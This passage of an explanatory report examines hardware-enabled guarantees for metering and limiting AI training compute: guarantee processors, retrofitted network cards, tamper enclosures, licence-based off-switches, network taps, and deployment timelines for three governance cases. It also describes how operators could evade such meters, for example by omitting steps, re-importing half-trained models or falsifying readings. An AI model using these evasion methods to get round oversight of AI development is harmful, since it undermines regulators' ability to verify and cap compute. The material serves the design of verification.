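The accelerator can then be a black box, because the guarantee processor checks results instead of relying on reports. If 1% of the declared blocks contained false results, 500 random checks would find at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%.

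However, an operator who wants a low total would omit steps rather than declare false ones, and repeating the declared arithmetic can't reveal an omitted step. The position on the data path helps, because undeclared work still needs inputs and its results must eventually leave. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds a second check, comparing all declared work with the chips' full capacity. Real jobs rarely reach peak speed, so an operator could still hide some work in the gap between the two.

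The Interlock also does not measure arithmetic just by sitting on the path. In their counting scheme, Petrie and Aarne assume that it already has a count for its accelerator, from performance counters, a scan of the programs sent to the chip, or power use. Relying on performance counters brings back the trust problem unless the guarantee processor also checks the results.

#### Counting one training run across many chips

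Usage records give totals per chip, but legal thresholds apply to a model. The Interlock could connect the two by attaching a log to all data that moves between accelerators. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would send back 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 a second time and report 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each accelerator and updating an entry only when a higher value arrives. A's log then lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million accelerators would be about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes they normally exchange.

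An operator could also save a half-trained model, bring it back as "external data" and start a new count. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor vouch for large inputs, or that the system accept them only after their hash has been registered for some months. They estimate that with a limit of $10^{26}$ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching $10^{27}$ in successive runs would take at least 30 months.

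#### Replacing the network card or the management chip

The closer the Interlock is to the accelerator's die, the more data it has to handle. An H100 moves about 3 TB a second to and from its memory, 900 GB over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast links between GPUs) and 128 GB over the PCIe connection to the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes 75 operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting these streams would take the equivalent of 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

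This favours the network card, which they consider the most promising component for outsiders to modify. Network cards already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon fits its own cards in racks of NVIDIA GPUs. But in NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, 72 Blackwell GPUs also exchange data over NVLink, and that traffic never reaches the network card. A processor on the card would therefore miss some of each accelerator's traffic, which weakens the black-box argument.

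The gap matters less for large training runs. At $10^{15}$ operations a second each, 72 chips would take 4.4 years to reach the EU's $10^{25}$ threshold, and chips five times faster would still take nearly 11 months. To finish sooner, a developer would have to use many racks, and the traffic between them would go through the network cards.

The server's management module is easier to replace, because it plugs in and has little effect on performance. It already reads the board's power use, and Axiado's server-management chips with Caliptra suggest that suitable parts exist. However, the module is off the main data path, so an attacker could falsify its readings more easily.

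An operator may be able to disconnect a retrofitted processor, which is the reason for sealing the server or rack in an enclosure. The enclosure has to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip, and technicians have to be able to make repairs. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run. At that run's rate of hardware faults, a sealed 72-GPU rack would have one about every five weeks and a sealed eight-GPU server about every 11 months. Not every fault needs a repair, and builders could include spare chips, but an enclosure that people open every few weeks is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

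### How long each route would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that vendors would need 1 to 4 years to add new hardware to all leading accelerator designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier development, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start active work. If they had started in October 2026, new hardware would displace the old between mid-2030 and late 2034.

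The second figure relies on rapid growth in the number of chips. NVIDIA's installed computing power has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, today's chips would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold, they would take 5.5 to 8 years to fall to those shares, and the whole estimate would rise to between 6.5 and 12 years.

The estimate also describes the frontier, which moves, while a legal threshold may stay fixed. Older chips could still perform a $10^{25}$-operation training run, even if nobody would choose them for a leading model. A regulator with a fixed threshold would therefore need firmware or retrofitted meters on old chips long after frontier developers had moved to newer ones.

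Petrie and Aarne outline a budget of $10 million to $100 million for an outside project to build a flexHEG around a network card. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, counting the open-ended work on sophisticated checks at its minimum. They think deployment could follow within 2 to 4 years if the parts fit easily into existing servers. Otherwise it would have to wait for vendors' next designs.

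### The 2027 goal and the prototypes

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set the goal of being ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. The public prototypes were far from ready for deployment at that scale.

The first was an effort, described by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By 2025 there was also a prototype that took high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator. Such a device has no access to the accelerator's data.

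In a LessWrong post recruiting for a company called TamperSec, jonathan h said the company's enclosures prevent nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The post gave no test results, and the engineering job it advertised included prototyping.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a guarantee processor on the data path of a data-centre accelerator inside a tested enclosure. A vendor that started a new chip design that month would be very unlikely to deploy it at scale by the end of 2027. Firmware could still be ready by then, and perhaps a simple network-card meter without a strong enclosure could too, but both would be less secure than the original goal assumed.

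### Case 1: a cooperative cloud company and its regulator

The best choice here is new firmware, with attested software logs where the cloud already supports them. The regulator can inspect the site, compare the records with bills and electricity use, and fine the company for gaps. A company that cheats has to rely on its employees to keep the secret. Petrie and Aarne compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees worked on the changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. The scandal shows that companies do attempt such schemes and that the schemes need many participants.

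The main danger is a quiet software exploit that the company can blame on a bug. Fast updates and a list of accepted firmware versions protect against this better than an enclosure does. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances and 5% to satisfy a regulation. On a $30,000 GPU, that is $300 to $600 typically and $1,500 under a regulation, which leaves little room for custom hardware.

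Metering in firmware requires the regulator to trust the vendor. A US agency might accept that, but an EU regulator would be relying on American companies, so it has more reason to ask NVIDIA to open its metering code. Once accelerators with Caliptra are common, Caliptra could take over the signing without changing the records.

### Case 2: exported chips with a hostile operator

If the exporting government trusts the vendor but can't inspect the chips, the best choice is adding a block to the next generation of chips. The operator can open the chips, keep them offline and ignore demands for records. It could also swap out a network card or management module, which largely rules out a separate processor. Firmware gives some protection to chips that are about to ship, but it relies on whatever physical security they already have.

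A meter alone would achieve little, because a hostile operator could stop sending records. The block should therefore work with a licence that runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a chip with thousands of security blocks, each of which starts with an allowance of zero at power-on. A valid licence adds to the allowance, each authorised operation subtracts one, and the block stops part of the chip when the allowance is used up. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

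This would solve two problems that usage records leave open. The licences cap the chip's work even if the operator never reports anything. Cutting the power can help the operator under a records system by destroying unsent records, but here it hurts the operator by wiping the remaining allowance. A Caliptra or OpenTitan block would still be useful for proving the chip's identity and for detailed records from operators who cooperate. The off-switch is still only a design. Its main threat model is a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group, and its more ambitious one is a national government with physical access.

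Export rules could also create demand for this hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* outlines a path in which companies first adopt secure network cards to protect their models, and governments then require them in certain overseas data centres. The US framework it used as an example lasted only months before the Trump administration moved to rescind it in May 2025.

### Case 3: a treaty between states that distrust each other's vendors

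Neither state would rely on firmware that the other's companies sign. An open-source Caliptra block is not much better, because a rival vendor would supply its counts and a rival might control the factory. The remaining option is to fit a separate processor.

Aarne and Petrie expect flexHEGs to offer their most distinctive advantages in international governance. There, the guarantee processor could accept an update only if enough parties sign it, say four states out of five, so no single state could veto a patch. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could also run the same instructions, so that two could outvote a dishonest third. But Aarne and Petrie concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that a state that helps design the device could plant a subtle weakness in it.

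In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya tries to avoid mutually trusted chips. Network taps copy the traffic on a data centre's cables and send the verifier only hashes of it, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks a random sample, and the operator loads it into a sealed facility that reruns the computation and releases only an agreed answer. Both sides guard the equipment, and devices from separate supply chains check each other. Cankaya wants the system to take weeks or months to deploy and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors.

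Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that taps work only if they catch all or almost all communication, so the verifier also has to look for hidden channels.

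For a treaty, the best choice is therefore separate hardware, starting with taps and adding guarantee processors if someone builds an enclosure that states will accept. Taps need no change to the accelerators, and each side can build its own, but they are unproven. Cankaya expects critics to improve the design on paper before anyone is ready to attack it in a laboratory.

Training is harder to verify than the use of finished models. A long run inside one cluster may send very little to the outside, so the verifier would also need taps between servers. One reply in the discussion under the online version, *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, recommends verifying the use of finished models first and relying on later audits until training checks are ready. Cankaya also doubts that total training compute, the figure a meter would supply, is enough to catch covert development.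 Signed totals from the accelerators could still help as a cross-check, because a total that disagrees with the re-run computation or the electricity bill would give inspectors a reason to visit.
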